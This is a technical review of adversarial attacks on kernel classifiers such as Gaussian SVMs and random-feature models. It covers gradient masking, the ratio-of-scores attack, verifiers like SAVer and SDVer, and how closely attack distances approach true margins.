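A flat region makes the gradient short. At $(-0.5,0)$ with $\gamma=100$, the gradient points straight at the boundary, but its length is about $1.4\times10^{-9}$. An attacker who adds 0.1 times the raw gradient moves about $1.4\times10^{-10}$ per step and makes almost no progress toward the boundary, which is 0.5 away. Rescaling every step to length 0.1, as PGD does, takes the attack across the boundary on the sixth step. Rescaling fails only if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. In single precision, the Gaussian similarity itself rounds to zero once $\gamma r^2$ exceeds about 104.

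Rescaling the gradient does not help when it points the wrong way. At $(-1.1,0)$ with $\gamma=1$, the gradient has length 0.147, which is not especially small, and normalised steps move the attack away from the boundary faster.

A random start can help here. On the horizontal line, the score for $\gamma=1$ peaks at $-1.033$. An attack that starts to the right of the peak descends across the boundary, and one that starts to the left ends at $-2.6$. A start drawn uniformly between $-2.6$ and $0.4$ therefore succeeds with probability $1.433/3$, or about 48 per cent. With five independent starts, the chance that all fail is only about 4 per cent.

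A random start is far less likely to succeed in many dimensions. Adding 782 coordinates in which the input and both centres are zero gives as many coordinates as an MNIST image has pixels, and leaves the true margin at 1.1. A uniformly random point in the 784-dimensional ball lies almost on its surface, where the score falls towards the boundary only for points displaced by more than 0.34 in the right horizontal direction. A typical displacement is $1.5/28$, about 0.05, so the chance that a random start succeeds is below one in a billion.

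Changing the objective is more dependable. If the attacker ignores the positive centre and only increases the similarity to the negative one, every step from $(-1.1,0)$ moves to the right, for any $\gamma$.

### Attack success by kernel precision

Han and Rubinstein's 2017 experiments show, on real data, how the gradient can mislead an attack. They predate AutoAttack and use plain gradient descent on the classifier's score.

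The experiments used three data sets. From MNIST, 50,000 training digits were split into five sets of 10,000, and two-class SVMs were trained on the first set for the digit pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 7. USPS consists of digits scanned from envelopes, with 7,291 training and 2,007 test images of $16\times16$ pixels. The pairs used from it were 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 6 and 7. Spambase contains 4,601 emails described by 57 features, and 3,000 of the emails were used for training.

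Each attack had 30 steps to change the classifier's decision, because longer attacks succeed more often but alter the images enough for a person to notice. When turning test images of a 1 into a 2, the attack succeeded every time at $\gamma=0.05$, in 36.3 per cent of cases at $\gamma=0.125$ and in 1.5 per cent at $\gamma=0.5$. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed between 98.6 and 99.8 per cent throughout, so a narrower kernel appeared to defend against the attack with little loss of accuracy. Against linear SVMs, the attack succeeded every time.

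Short gradients cannot be the main cause of these failures. Han and Rubinstein scale each step by its largest pixel change, so however short the gradient is, that pixel moves by 5 to 10 grey levels on the first step and by 27 to 55 on the thirtieth. A pixel that changed most at every step, always in the same direction, would move more than twice the full brightness range in 30 steps. Most of the failed attacks probably could have reached the boundary but moved in other directions. Han and Rubinstein note that making an image less similar to its own class does not necessarily make it similar to the other class.

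SVMs trained on a small data set in the plane show how the gradient can mislead an attack. Test accuracy is 100 per cent with both $\gamma=100$ and $\gamma=10{,}000$. The attack moves two inputs to the boundary under the wider kernel ($\gamma=100$), but under the narrower one ($\gamma=10{,}000$) it either moves them away from the boundary or takes many more steps to reach it.

The drop also appeared under tighter limits on the perturbation. In a second run on MNIST, no pixel could change by more than 0.3 of the brightness range, and the total $L_1$ change had to stay below 39.2, or an average of 5 per cent of the range per pixel. Success in turning a 1 into a 2 fell from 92.7 per cent at $\gamma=0.05$ to 30.4 per cent at $\gamma=0.1$. Many of the earlier perturbations had been large, so at $\gamma=0.01$ the limits cut success in turning a 3 into a 4 from 100 to 34.5 per cent.

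Han and Rubinstein call the drop a phase transition and report one in every case. That description fits the MNIST pairs, but the decline on Spambase is more gradual. There, the rate at which spam passes as legitimate mail falls from 41.8 per cent at $\gamma=0.2$ to 13.3 per cent at $\gamma=100$. They also say that a larger $\gamma$ does not in itself produce robustness, since raising it further after the drop brings little benefit. Yet they conclude that suitably reducing smoothness makes an SVM more robust to the attack, with the important limitation that this conclusion covers only the attack they tested.

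### Predicting success from the support vectors

To predict the success rate without running the attack, Han and Rubinstein compute the share of support vectors that lie within $2/\sqrt\gamma$ of a support vector of the opposite class. At that distance the Gaussian similarity is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, so this share includes the support vectors on which the nearest one of the opposite class still has some influence. They argue that descent gets trapped in the gap between the classes if the gap is wider than $2/\sqrt\gamma$.

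On the MNIST digits 1 and 2, the predictor and the measured success rate compare as follows:

| $\gamma$ | Success, 1 into 2 | Predictor | Success, 2 into 1 | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 17.0% | 59.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.1% | 68.4% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.125 | 36.3% | 35.0% | 15.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% |

The predicted and observed success rates agree well for 1 into 2, and about as well for the other MNIST pairs at $\gamma=0.05$. For 4 into 3, the predictor gives 79.7 per cent and the attack succeeded in 82.5 per cent of cases. For 5 into 7, the figures are 75.6 and 71.1 per cent.

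In other cases the predictor is far from the attack's actual success rate, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. For 5 into 7 at $\gamma=0.1$, the predictor is 0.2 per cent, but the attack succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. For USPS zeros into ones at $\gamma=0.01$, the predictor is 100 per cent, but the success rate is 25.3 per cent. The gap is largest for ones into zeros at $\gamma=0.06$, where the predictor is 98.3 per cent and the success rate is 8.0 per cent.

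Han and Rubinstein report a strong correlation, but both quantities fall as $\gamma$ grows, so they would correlate even if one did not explain the other. The predictor also leaves out the position of the attacked input. In the two-centre example, the predictor is 100 per cent for every $\gamma$ up to 1 and zero above that, whereas the gradient reverses at a $\gamma$ between 0.14 and 1.31, depending on where the attack starts.

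They also conclude from the correlation that a wide gap between the support vectors of opposite classes makes a model more secure. This would follow if the first attack had failed because no small perturbation existed, but their second attack shows that small perturbations did exist, at least with ten classes.

### Descending a ratio of scores

Han and Rubinstein trained SVMs on all ten MNIST digits, with one score per class. The attack used so far lowers the highest score. It succeeded for more than 91 per cent of the test images at $\gamma=0.05$, but for only 24.4 and 23.7 per cent on two SVMs with a narrower kernel, $\gamma=0.5$, each trained on a different set of 10,000 digits. The narrower kernel was also more accurate, at 94.8 per cent against about 87, so it looked like the better choice for both accuracy and resistance to the attack.

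The second attack descends the ratio of the two highest scores, $f_1$ and $f_2$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta_t\,\nabla\!\left(\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_2(x_t)}\right).$$

The attack succeeded every time against five SVMs with $\gamma=0.5$, each tested on 800 digits. The mean $L_1$ change was 17.8 for the first SVM and ranged from 17.4 to 18.1 across all five, or about 2.3 per cent of the brightness range per pixel. The same attack needed changes of 19.3 to 20.9 on linear SVMs. Han and Rubinstein also tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 10 on MNIST, and the success rate was 100 per cent for every value.

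So small perturbations did exist for the three-quarters of images on which plain descent failed, and the predictor had forecast only the failure of that attack. The attack distances put the average true $L_1$ margin of the narrow-kernel SVM at no more than about 18. They do not establish whether its margin is larger or smaller than that of the linear SVM, but they remove the reason for thinking it large.

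#### Why the ratio works

When both scores are positive, the direction of the step is that of

$$\frac{\nabla f_2}{f_2}-\frac{\nabla f_1}{f_1}.$$

Dividing each gradient by its own score turns absolute changes in the score into relative ones. A class whose score is tiny because its support vectors are far away then affects the direction as much as the current class does.

The two-centre example illustrates this if we treat the similarities to the two centres as the scores of two classes. The logarithm of their ratio is $-4\gamma$ times the horizontal coordinate, which is linear, so its gradient points straight at the boundary from every input and for every $\gamma$. The attack that reached $(-2.6,0)$ used the difference of the same two similarities as its score.

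#### Where the ratio fails

If $f_2$ is negative and $f_1$ positive, the step that lowers the ratio raises both scores, although the attacker wants to lower $f_1$. This happened on USPS, where the second-highest score was always negative and success at $\gamma=0.5$ rose only from 38.2 to 71.2 per cent. On a network of 600 Gaussian units trained on MNIST, where the second-highest score was also negative, the ratio did slightly worse than plain descent, at 74.1 against 79.9 per cent.

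Han and Rubinstein had the same problem when they aimed for a particular wrong digit. They could turn few images into a 0, because the score for 0 was always negative. Turning images into a 6 first and then into a 0 doubled the success rate.

With two classes, the scores are $f$ and $-f$, so their ratio is always $-1$ and cannot guide an attack. Han and Rubinstein therefore never re-attacked the two-class SVMs that had produced the steepest drops. The ten-class results make it likely that those SVMs had small margins too. An attacker could test this by summing the positive and negative terms of a two-class score separately and descending the ratio of the two sums.

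The other gap is that Han and Rubinstein report no baseline run with the difference $f_1-f_2$, which later attacks use as a loss. Their baseline, plain descent, lowered the top score without regard to the runner-up. They argue that the difference has the same flaw as plain descent, because both scores can fall together without changing order. The two-centre example supports this argument, but some of the gain from 24 to 100 per cent may still come simply from taking the second class into account.

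### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine neural network defences accepted at one major conference, all of which claimed, without proof, to withstand a white-box attacker. Seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

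"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) describes gradients that are useless to an attacker because they are missing or incorrect, because the model adds randomness, or because a very deep computation makes them vanish or explode. The paper also includes functions that are differentiable everywhere but whose gradient does not lead to the highest loss overall. The Gaussian SVM with a large $\gamma$ fits this description, although nobody designed it to resist attacks.

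#### Random features for the Laplacian kernel

In 2026, Yadav and colleagues found a different kind of masking in random feature classifiers. These classifiers replace the sum over training points with a weighted sum of $m$ random waves $\cos(\langle w,x\rangle+c)$, so the computation needed for a prediction does not depend on the number of training points. If the frequency vectors $w$ are suitably distributed, the dot product between the features of two inputs approximates the kernel.

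Yadav and colleagues trained a classifier with 50,000 random features for the Laplacian kernel on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. They attacked it with PGD and with the black-box attack SPSA:

| $L_\infty$ budget | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
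| 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% |

The lower figure is the closer estimate of robust accuracy. At a budget of 20/255, an evaluator using only PGD would have reported 81 per cent, but the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 8.6 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The table comes from a single random draw of the features, but Yadav and colleagues also found masking on the other image sets they tested, and with the square loss as well as cross-entropy.

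They attribute it to the distribution of the frequencies. The Gaussian kernel's frequencies are normally distributed, while the Laplacian kernel's follow a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tail occasionally produces enormous values. In one dimension, the largest of 50,000 draws is typically about $4/\sigma$ for the Gaussian kernel and tens of thousands divided by $\sigma$ for the Laplacian.

A wave with frequency $\omega$ has a slope of up to $\omega$, but the slope changes sign within a distance of $\pi/\omega$. The highest-frequency waves can therefore dominate the gradient without indicating what the score is even a short distance away. Yadav and colleagues suggest that, over many steps, PGD recovers from the occasional bad gradient of a Gaussian classifier, but much less well from the bad gradients of a Laplacian classifier.

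SPSA is less sensitive to fast waves because it compares the loss at two points a small distance apart. Measured between $x-\alpha$ and $x+\alpha$, the slope of $\cos(\omega x)$ is

$$-\sin(\omega x)\,\frac{\sin(\omega\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

which never exceeds $1/\alpha$ in size. For all but the smallest budgets Yadav and colleagues use $\alpha=0.001$, so a wave with a frequency of 30,000 contributes at most a thirtieth of its true slope.

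This explanation is plausible, but Yadav and colleagues did not test it directly, for instance by removing the highest frequencies, and they say they have not fully characterised the masking. The approximation seems to be at fault, not the Laplacian kernel itself, because SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD on the exact kernel machines with either kernel. SPSA was also weaker on Gaussian random features, where a budget of 8/255 on FashionMNIST left a robust accuracy of 49.2 per cent under SPSA and 42.9 per cent under PGD.

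### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that point to masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

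The Laplacian random features fail the black-box check badly, and Han and Rubinstein's ten-class SVMs fail a version of it. Han and Rubinstein computed perturbations by descending the ratio on one SVM, then applied them to another trained on different digits. The perturbations fooled the second SVM in 65 to 72 per cent of cases within 15 steps. Plain descent with full access to the target and 30 steps had succeeded in 24 per cent.

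The two-centre classifier with $\gamma=1$ shows which checks can detect that an attack is moving in the wrong direction. Raising the budget works, because the attack from $(-1.1,0)$ fails at every budget, even an unlimited one. Random sampling works in the plane, where about 8 per cent of the budget disc lies beyond the boundary, but with 784 coordinates that share is effectively zero and no feasible number of samples would find a point there. Comparing the iterative attack with a single-step one does not help, because both move left.

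The black-box check also fails here if it uses SPSA with a small $\alpha$, because SPSA then estimates the same misleading gradient with added noise. Along the horizontal line, the estimated direction reverses only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.77, which is more than a length scale, and Yadav and colleagues never use a value above 0.001. Their finding that SPSA is weaker than PGD on exact kernel machines is good evidence that these machines lack the fine ripples that spoil the Laplacian random features, but hardly any evidence against a smooth score that slopes the wrong way.

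Attacks tuned on neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. They think this unlikely because kernel machines should have a smooth loss surface, on which gradient attacks work well. But smoothness does not guarantee that these attacks succeed. The two-centre score has derivatives of every order, and so do the Gaussian SVMs on which plain descent failed for three-quarters of the images. The concern is greatest for narrow kernels, so Yadav and colleagues' finding that shorter length scales tend to raise robust accuracy under PGD may reflect failed attacks rather than greater robustness.

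Passing all five checks would not rule out gradient obfuscation either. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside a neural network and had passed the checklist. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255, one version of the defence appeared to raise robust accuracy under PGD from 50.9 to 60.6 per cent. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent, below that of the baseline without noise.

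Exact kernel machines contain no noise to average out, but the check still has to suit the way the gradient could fail. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also objects to checklists, but because they give a yes or no when gradient masking comes in degrees. It proposes metrics for the extent of masking in neural networks.

An evaluator can check a gradient-based attack on a kernel classifier without using gradients. The check uses the nearest training example that belongs to another class and is classified correctly. The decision must change somewhere on the straight line between the input and this example, and bisection finds such a point. From $(-1.1,0)$, the distance to that point is 1.1, the exact margin, for every $\gamma$. On images, this distance will usually be much larger than the margin, but if PGD fails at a budget above it, PGD has certainly missed an adversarial example.

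## How close attacks come to the true margin

The gap at a single input is the ratio of its attack distance to its certified radius. For the Gaussian-kernel classifiers that Hein and Andriushchenko trained on MNIST, the averages of the two differed by factors of 33 to 69. On a test set with a fixed perturbation budget, the gap is the share of inputs left undecided after the verifier has certified some and the attack has broken others. If 70 per cent are certified and 20 per cent fall to the attack or are misclassified from the start, robust accuracy lies between 70 and 80 per cent. We cannot tell from these results whether an undecided input needs a better attack or a better verifier.

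### Running an SVM on a box of inputs

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) presents SAVer, a verifier for linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels. SAVer uses abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that computes with sets of values rather than single values. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the allowed inputs form a box with one interval per pixel. SAVer evaluates the score formula on this box and obtains an interval that contains every score the attacker can reach. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the attacker cannot change the decision. Otherwise, SAVer returns "don't know".

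Plain interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it treats two occurrences of the same pixel as unrelated. For $x$ between $-c$ and $c$, it bounds $x-x$ by $[-2c,2c]$, although the answer is always 0. In a kernel score, each pixel occurs once for every support vector, so these overestimates accumulate. SAVer therefore also writes each pixel as its original value plus a multiple of an unknown $e_j$ between $-1$ and $1$. Addition and subtraction preserve the $e_j$ terms, so $x-x$ cancels. Products and exponentials are not linear in the $e_j$, so SAVer replaces them with a linear approximation and an error term. A new error term for every support vector would make the computation too slow, so SAVer combines them all into one, which gives a reduced affine form.

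Ranzato and Zanella compare intervals with reduced affine forms on an SVM with four support vectors in the plane and a quadratic kernel, at the input $(5,1)$. For an $L_\infty$ budget of 1, intervals bound the score between $-9.2$ and $12.7$, which leaves its sign undetermined. Reduced affine forms bound it between 0.13 and 3.25, which proves that the classification cannot change. (The paper prints 0.20 and 3.07 because it takes the range of each squared term from the corners of the box and misses the zero in the middle.) With the printed weights, intervals can certify a radius of about 0.15 and reduced affine forms about 1.06, while the true $L_\infty$ margin is about 2.0. Both methods are sound, but they are incomplete because they cannot prove that the SVM is robust at $(5,1)$ for a budget of 1.5.

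Neither representation is always better. On the square where $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from $-1$ to $1$, intervals bound the polynomial $(1+2x_1-x_2)^2-\frac14(2+x_1+x_2)^2$ by $[-4,16]$ and reduced affine forms by $[-7,15]$. SAVer computes both and keeps the overlap. (Here too the printed reduced affine result, $[-6,14]$, is slightly off: the polynomial equals 15 at $(1,-1)$.)

With a Gaussian kernel, SAVer bounds the squared distance from the box to each support vector and then applies the exponential. In the two-centre example, intervals alone certify an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.84 at $(-1.1,0)$, provided that squares stay non-negative. The true margin is 1.1, and the RKHS-norm certificates gave 0.71 and 0.37 after conversion. The interval calculation succeeds whenever the largest distance from the positive centre to a point in the box is less than the smallest distance from the negative centre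 to a point in the box. This comparison doesn't involve $\gamma$, so the 0.84 holds for every $\gamma$. Intervals work less well for a trained SVM, which has thousands of support vectors, because interval arithmetic lets each similarity take its worst value at a different point of the box.

For a linear classifier with two classes, SAVer is complete. It first collects the weights into a single vector $w$, so each pixel occurs only once and the interval of scores is exact. SAVer can therefore certify every radius up to the true $L_\infty$ margin.

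Completeness does not extend to ten classes, where 45 two-class SVMs vote. A class may win the vote everywhere in the box even if it loses one pairwise comparison at one point and a different one at another. SAVer establishes only that each comparison could go either way within the box, so it has to allow for the class losing both at the same point.

### Certified shares on MNIST

Zanella, in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, a short paper with the same title, lists SAVer's results for a Gaussian-kernel SVM on MNIST:

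| $L_\infty$ budget | Certified share |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.83% |
| 0.03 | 99.19% |
| 0.05 | 93.58% |
| 0.07 | 67.76% |
| 0.08 | 48.02% |
| 0.10 | 16.38% |

Each image takes about 0.42 seconds, whatever the budget. Ranzato and Zanella remove misclassified images, about 3 per cent of the test set for this kernel, before computing such shares. If Zanella does the same, the second row implies a robust accuracy of at least 96 per cent at a budget close to 8/255.

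About half of the digits have a certified radius of nearly 0.08, far more than the closed-form certificates achieved. Hein and Andriushchenko's best average was 0.0021 after conversion to $L_\infty$. The ratio is about 37, but the comparison is not clean because the two classifiers differ. Converting from $L_2$ can shrink a certified radius by a similar factor, 28 on 784 pixels, and SAVer avoids that loss by working on the $L_\infty$ box directly.

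The steep fall between 0.05 and 0.10 is harder to interpret, because it may reflect either the SVM's true margins or the growing looseness of the bounds. Ranzato and Zanella also find that SVMs trained on more images get fewer certificates, which they attribute to overfitting. But more training images usually mean more support vectors, and each one adds approximation error to SAVer's bound, so this error alone could produce the same trend.

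*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) listed SAVer as the only known verifier for SVMs. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023) introduced a second, SDVer, in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*. SDVer treats the SVM as a small feedforward network. For the Gaussian kernel, one layer subtracts each support vector from the input and squares the differences, the next sums the squares and applies the exponential, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. SDVer then minimizes the score over the box without requiring the equations between layers to hold exactly. Instead, it scales each violation by a multiplier and adds it to the score. For any choice of multipliers, the resulting minimum is a valid lower bound on the true one, so SDVer can adjust the multipliers step by step to raise the bound and stop as soon as it is positive.

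Liu and colleagues compared the two verifiers on pairs of classes, such as the digits 4 and 9 or shirts and coats, using the first 100 test images of each data set. With linear kernels, the certified shares were identical because SAVer is already complete there. With Gaussian kernels, SDVer certified clearly more images at the same budgets, though the shares are reported only as curves. So some inputs that SAVer leaves undecided are robust, and part of the steep fall is probably due to SAVer's looser bound. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SDVer's tighter bound takes longer to compute.

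Looseness also makes it harder to compare different kinds of model. On the first 100 MNIST test digits at a budget of 0.03, Ranzato and Zanella certify every correctly classified image for the Gaussian SVM. DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, certifies about 80 per cent for a network trained on PGD examples and about 10 per cent for an ordinary one. Each figure depends on the verifier as much as on the model, so the SVM does not necessarily have larger margins.

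### Splitting the box

A verifier can get tighter bounds by cutting the box into pieces and bounding each piece separately, though this takes more computing time. In the two-centre example, a single box around $(-1.1,0)$ gives a proof only up to a radius of 0.84. Proving a radius of 1 takes nine boxes. The verifier first cuts the box vertically at $-1.1$. The left half passes without further cutting, and the right half passes after repeated horizontal halving into eight strips, which are narrower towards the top and bottom.

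Branch and bound does this systematically by keeping a list of boxes, each with a lower bound on the score inside it, and always splitting the box with the lowest bound. The score at any point in a box is an upper bound on the minimum, so the algorithm can stop when the lowest score found is close to the smallest lower bound.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) applies branch and bound to Gaussian process classifiers, which are closely related to SVMs. A Gaussian process classifier treats the score as a random function with the kernel as its covariance. After training, the mean score at $x$ is a weighted sum of kernel values, as in any kernel classifier, but the score also has a variance. The class probability is the average of a squashing function, such as the logistic function, over the distribution of the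 score. Blaas and colleagues bound the mean and variance on each box, use these to bound the probability, and prove that the algorithm reaches any chosen tolerance in finitely many steps.

Most of that work is unnecessary for an ordinary kernel classifier. With two classes and a symmetric squashing function, the probability exceeds one half exactly when the mean score is positive, so the decision depends only on the mean. Blaas and colleagues can bound the mean on a box in time proportional to the number of training points. They need to solve quadratic and linear programmes only because of the variance.

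In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs the attacker may change. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once produces $2^{784}$ boxes. Blaas and colleagues therefore let only ten pixels vary in one MNIST image and three in another.

A gradient attack that relies on a linear approximation of the classifier was checked against proven bounds, with results shown for four points: one in a synthetic planar data set, one email and two images. The attack failed at the planar point and on both images, although the bounds proved that adversarial examples existed. On the images it failed even when the chosen pixels could take any legal value. At the planar point the gradient leads away from the boundary, so the attack fails however large the budget. The attack fails for the same reason in the two-centre example, but here the classifier is trained and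 the bounds independently prove the attack wrong. We cannot tell from four selected points how often this happens.

According to Blaas and colleagues, Smith and co-workers (2019) bound the mean score of a two-class Gaussian process when the attacker may change a limited number of inputs by any amount. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè and Blaas, 2021) extends branch and bound to regression and gives formulas for most kernels used in practice.

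### Where an exact distance is within reach

For a linear kernel, the true margin has a formula in every norm and dimension. With a quadratic kernel and two classes, finding the $L_2$ margin means minimising a quadratic function under one quadratic constraint. Standard methods solve this problem exactly, even when the constraint is not convex.

The true margin is harder to find for the same kernel under $L_\infty$. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm that either certifies a chosen radius or finds an adversarial example within a fixed multiple of it. This determines the margin only to within that multiple.

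There is no formula for the true margin of a classifier with a Gaussian kernel. Branch and bound can approximate the margin to any precision by testing one radius after another, but this is practical only when there are few input features or the score is nearly linear over the box of allowed perturbations. An SVM on full MNIST images meets neither condition, so we know only lower and upper bounds on its true margins.

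### Attack distances against exact ones

ReLU units output the larger of their input and zero, so neural networks that use them are piecewise linear. A mixed-integer programming solver can therefore find the exact nearest point on the decision boundary if the network is small enough. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) used this method to measure how much attacks overestimate the true $L_\infty$ margin, and released the results as the UG100 data set.

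Marro and Lombardi took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR10. For each data set, they trained three small architectures in three ways: ordinary training, training on PGD examples, and a variant of PGD training that makes exact solving easier. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on every image, including PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and uniform noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example found. They then ran the exact solver MIPVerify on the same image. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

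| Averages over nine networks | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of the mean attack distance | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Images with an error below 1/255 | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| $R^2$ between attack and exact distance | 0.992 | 0.997 |

A faster set of attack parameters did about as well, with excesses of 4.65 and 2.04 per cent.

The last row gives $R^2$, which measures how well a straight line predicts the exact distance from the attack distance. An attack that always returned twice the true margin would still have a perfect $R^2$. Marro and Lombardi care about this measure because they propose to run an attack on each incoming input and reject inputs too close to the boundary. A predictable error is not a problem for that use, since a correction can remove it.

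These figures are for the best of seven attacks, not PGD alone. They also exclude the images for which the solver could not establish the exact distance, on average 12 per cent for MNIST and 16 per cent for CIFAR10. If those images are also harder for the attacks, the true excess is larger. The networks are also weak by current standards. With ordinary training, those for CIFAR10 classify only about half of the test images correctly.

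Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an $L_\infty$ attack on a ReLU network can succeed is NP-complete, so no efficient attack can be exact on all such networks unless P equals NP. Their measurements show that trained networks can be much easier to attack than the worst case.

#### What carries over to kernels

The same experiment could be run on a kernel machine with few input variables, with branch and bound in place of MIPVerify. Using a pool of different attacks should help at least as much as it does for networks. A pool of only gradient attacks on the score would not be enough, because they can all follow the same misleading gradient.

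The excess of 2 to 5 per cent does not carry over to kernel classifiers. A ReLU network's gradient is constant inside each linear piece, and its score need not fade far from the training data. A Gaussian-kernel score fades in every direction, and when the kernel is narrow, descending the score can lead away from the boundary. At $(-1.1,0)$ with $\gamma=1$, PGD started at the input finds no adversarial example at any budget, so the excess is infinite. Plain gradient descent failed on three-quarters of the digits for Han and Rubinstein's ten-class SVMs with narrow kernels. An excess of a few per cent seems plausible for wide kernels, whose scores are nearly linear between the input and the boundary, but Marro and Lombardi tested no kernel machines.

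### Sampled slopes are not certificates

Hein and Andriushchenko's bound divides the score margin by the largest slope in a ball around the input. CLEVER, a 2018 method, estimates that slope by computing the slope at random points in the ball and fitting an extreme value distribution to the largest values. It works on networks too large for a verifier, and its result looks like a certified radius but is only an estimate.

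CLEVER only estimates a bound on the safe distance, so its result is not guaranteed to be a bound, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. If the sampled gradients miss the steepest regions, CLEVER underestimates the slope and overestimates the safe distance, and gradient masking makes this likely. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method samples gradients at many random points, so some will probably fall outside a small region where gradients are misleading.

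For a narrow Gaussian kernel in many dimensions, random sampling can badly underestimate the steepest slope near an input. Suppose the two-centre classifier with $\gamma=1$ is padded with zeros to 784 coordinates, and points are drawn at random from the $L_2$ ball of radius 1.5 around the input $(-1.1,0,\dots,0)$. Nearly all of them lie far from both centres, where the score is small and the slopes are about 0.3. The steepest slope in the ball is 1.47. Dividing the score margin, 0.978, by 0.3 gives a safe radius of more than 3, which would imply that the whole ball is safe even though the boundary is only 1.1 from the input.

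### Ranking inputs by their score

Sometimes the order of the margins is enough, for instance to pick out the inputs most at risk. In a margin-consistent classifier, the score margin $s(x)$ ranks inputs exactly as the true margin does, so it could be used instead, and it takes only one evaluation to compute. Ngnawé and colleagues measured rank correlations for 32 neural networks. Without ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means that a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs is in the right order. The score ordered at least 84 per cent of pairs correctly for all but two of the networks, and 64 per cent for the weakest. Because the study tested only neural networks, the results don't show whether any trained kernel machine is margin-consistent.

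To satisfy the definition, a kernel classifier must give equal score margins to inputs with equal true margins, so $s$ must be an increasing function of $m_p$ alone. In each class, every surface of constant score must keep a constant distance from the decision boundary.

With a Gaussian kernel, the score can be a poor guide to the true margin. Without a constant term, the score approaches zero far from the data, even where the true margin keeps growing. The score also depends on how close an input is to the training points, even near the boundary. In the two-centre example with $\gamma=1$, the point $(-0.5,0)$ has a score of 0.67 and $(-0.6,1)$ has a score of 0.29, although the second point is farther from the boundary. With $\gamma=0.1$, the scores are 0.177 and 0.190, so the farther point has the higher score.

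A weaker condition guarantees part of the ranking. Suppose the score margin grows by an average of between $\ell$ and $L$ per unit of distance along the shortest route from the boundary to each input. Then $s(x)$ lies between $\ell\,m_p(x)$ and $L\,m_p(x)$, so the score orders two inputs correctly whenever their true margins differ by a factor of more than $L/\ell$. For $L_2$ and a Gaussian kernel, $L$ can be set to $\|f\|/\sigma$, where $\|f\|$ is the RKHS norm. The kernel does not determine a value for $\ell$, which can be close to zero for inputs far from the training data.

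If there is no constant term, the logarithm of the ratio between the positive and negative parts of the score may rank inputs by margin better than the score itself. It gives the same decisions and takes no more computation. In the two-centre example this logarithm is linear in the input, which is why descending the ratio works there, and its absolute value orders all inputs correctly for every $\gamma$. With many support vectors it is no longer linear, and measuring how much of the ordering remains requires comparing it with attack distances or, in low dimensions, exact distances.

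## Kernel machines and neural networks under the same attacks

Researchers disagree on whether kernel classifiers are harder to attack than neural networks. Wang (2021) reports in the abstract of an MIT thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, that kernel classifiers and networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues (2026) conclude that, without adversarial training, kernel machines are more robust. They call Wang's thesis the closest earlier work and say it tested SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels.

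Part of the disagreement is about what counts as robust. Under an $L_\infty$ attack with a budget of 8/255 on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the Gaussian SVM that Yadav and colleagues trained keeps 50.7 per cent accuracy, while a small convolutional network keeps 26.9 per cent. At 40/255, both fall to zero. The SVM is therefore more robust than the network, but not robust in absolute terms. Yadav and colleagues attribute the rest of the disagreement to tuning and to the Laplacian kernel.

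Wang's abstract also reports theoretical evidence that ordinary and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned. It concludes that a robust classifier needs either a training objective aimed at robustness or a good choice of model family.

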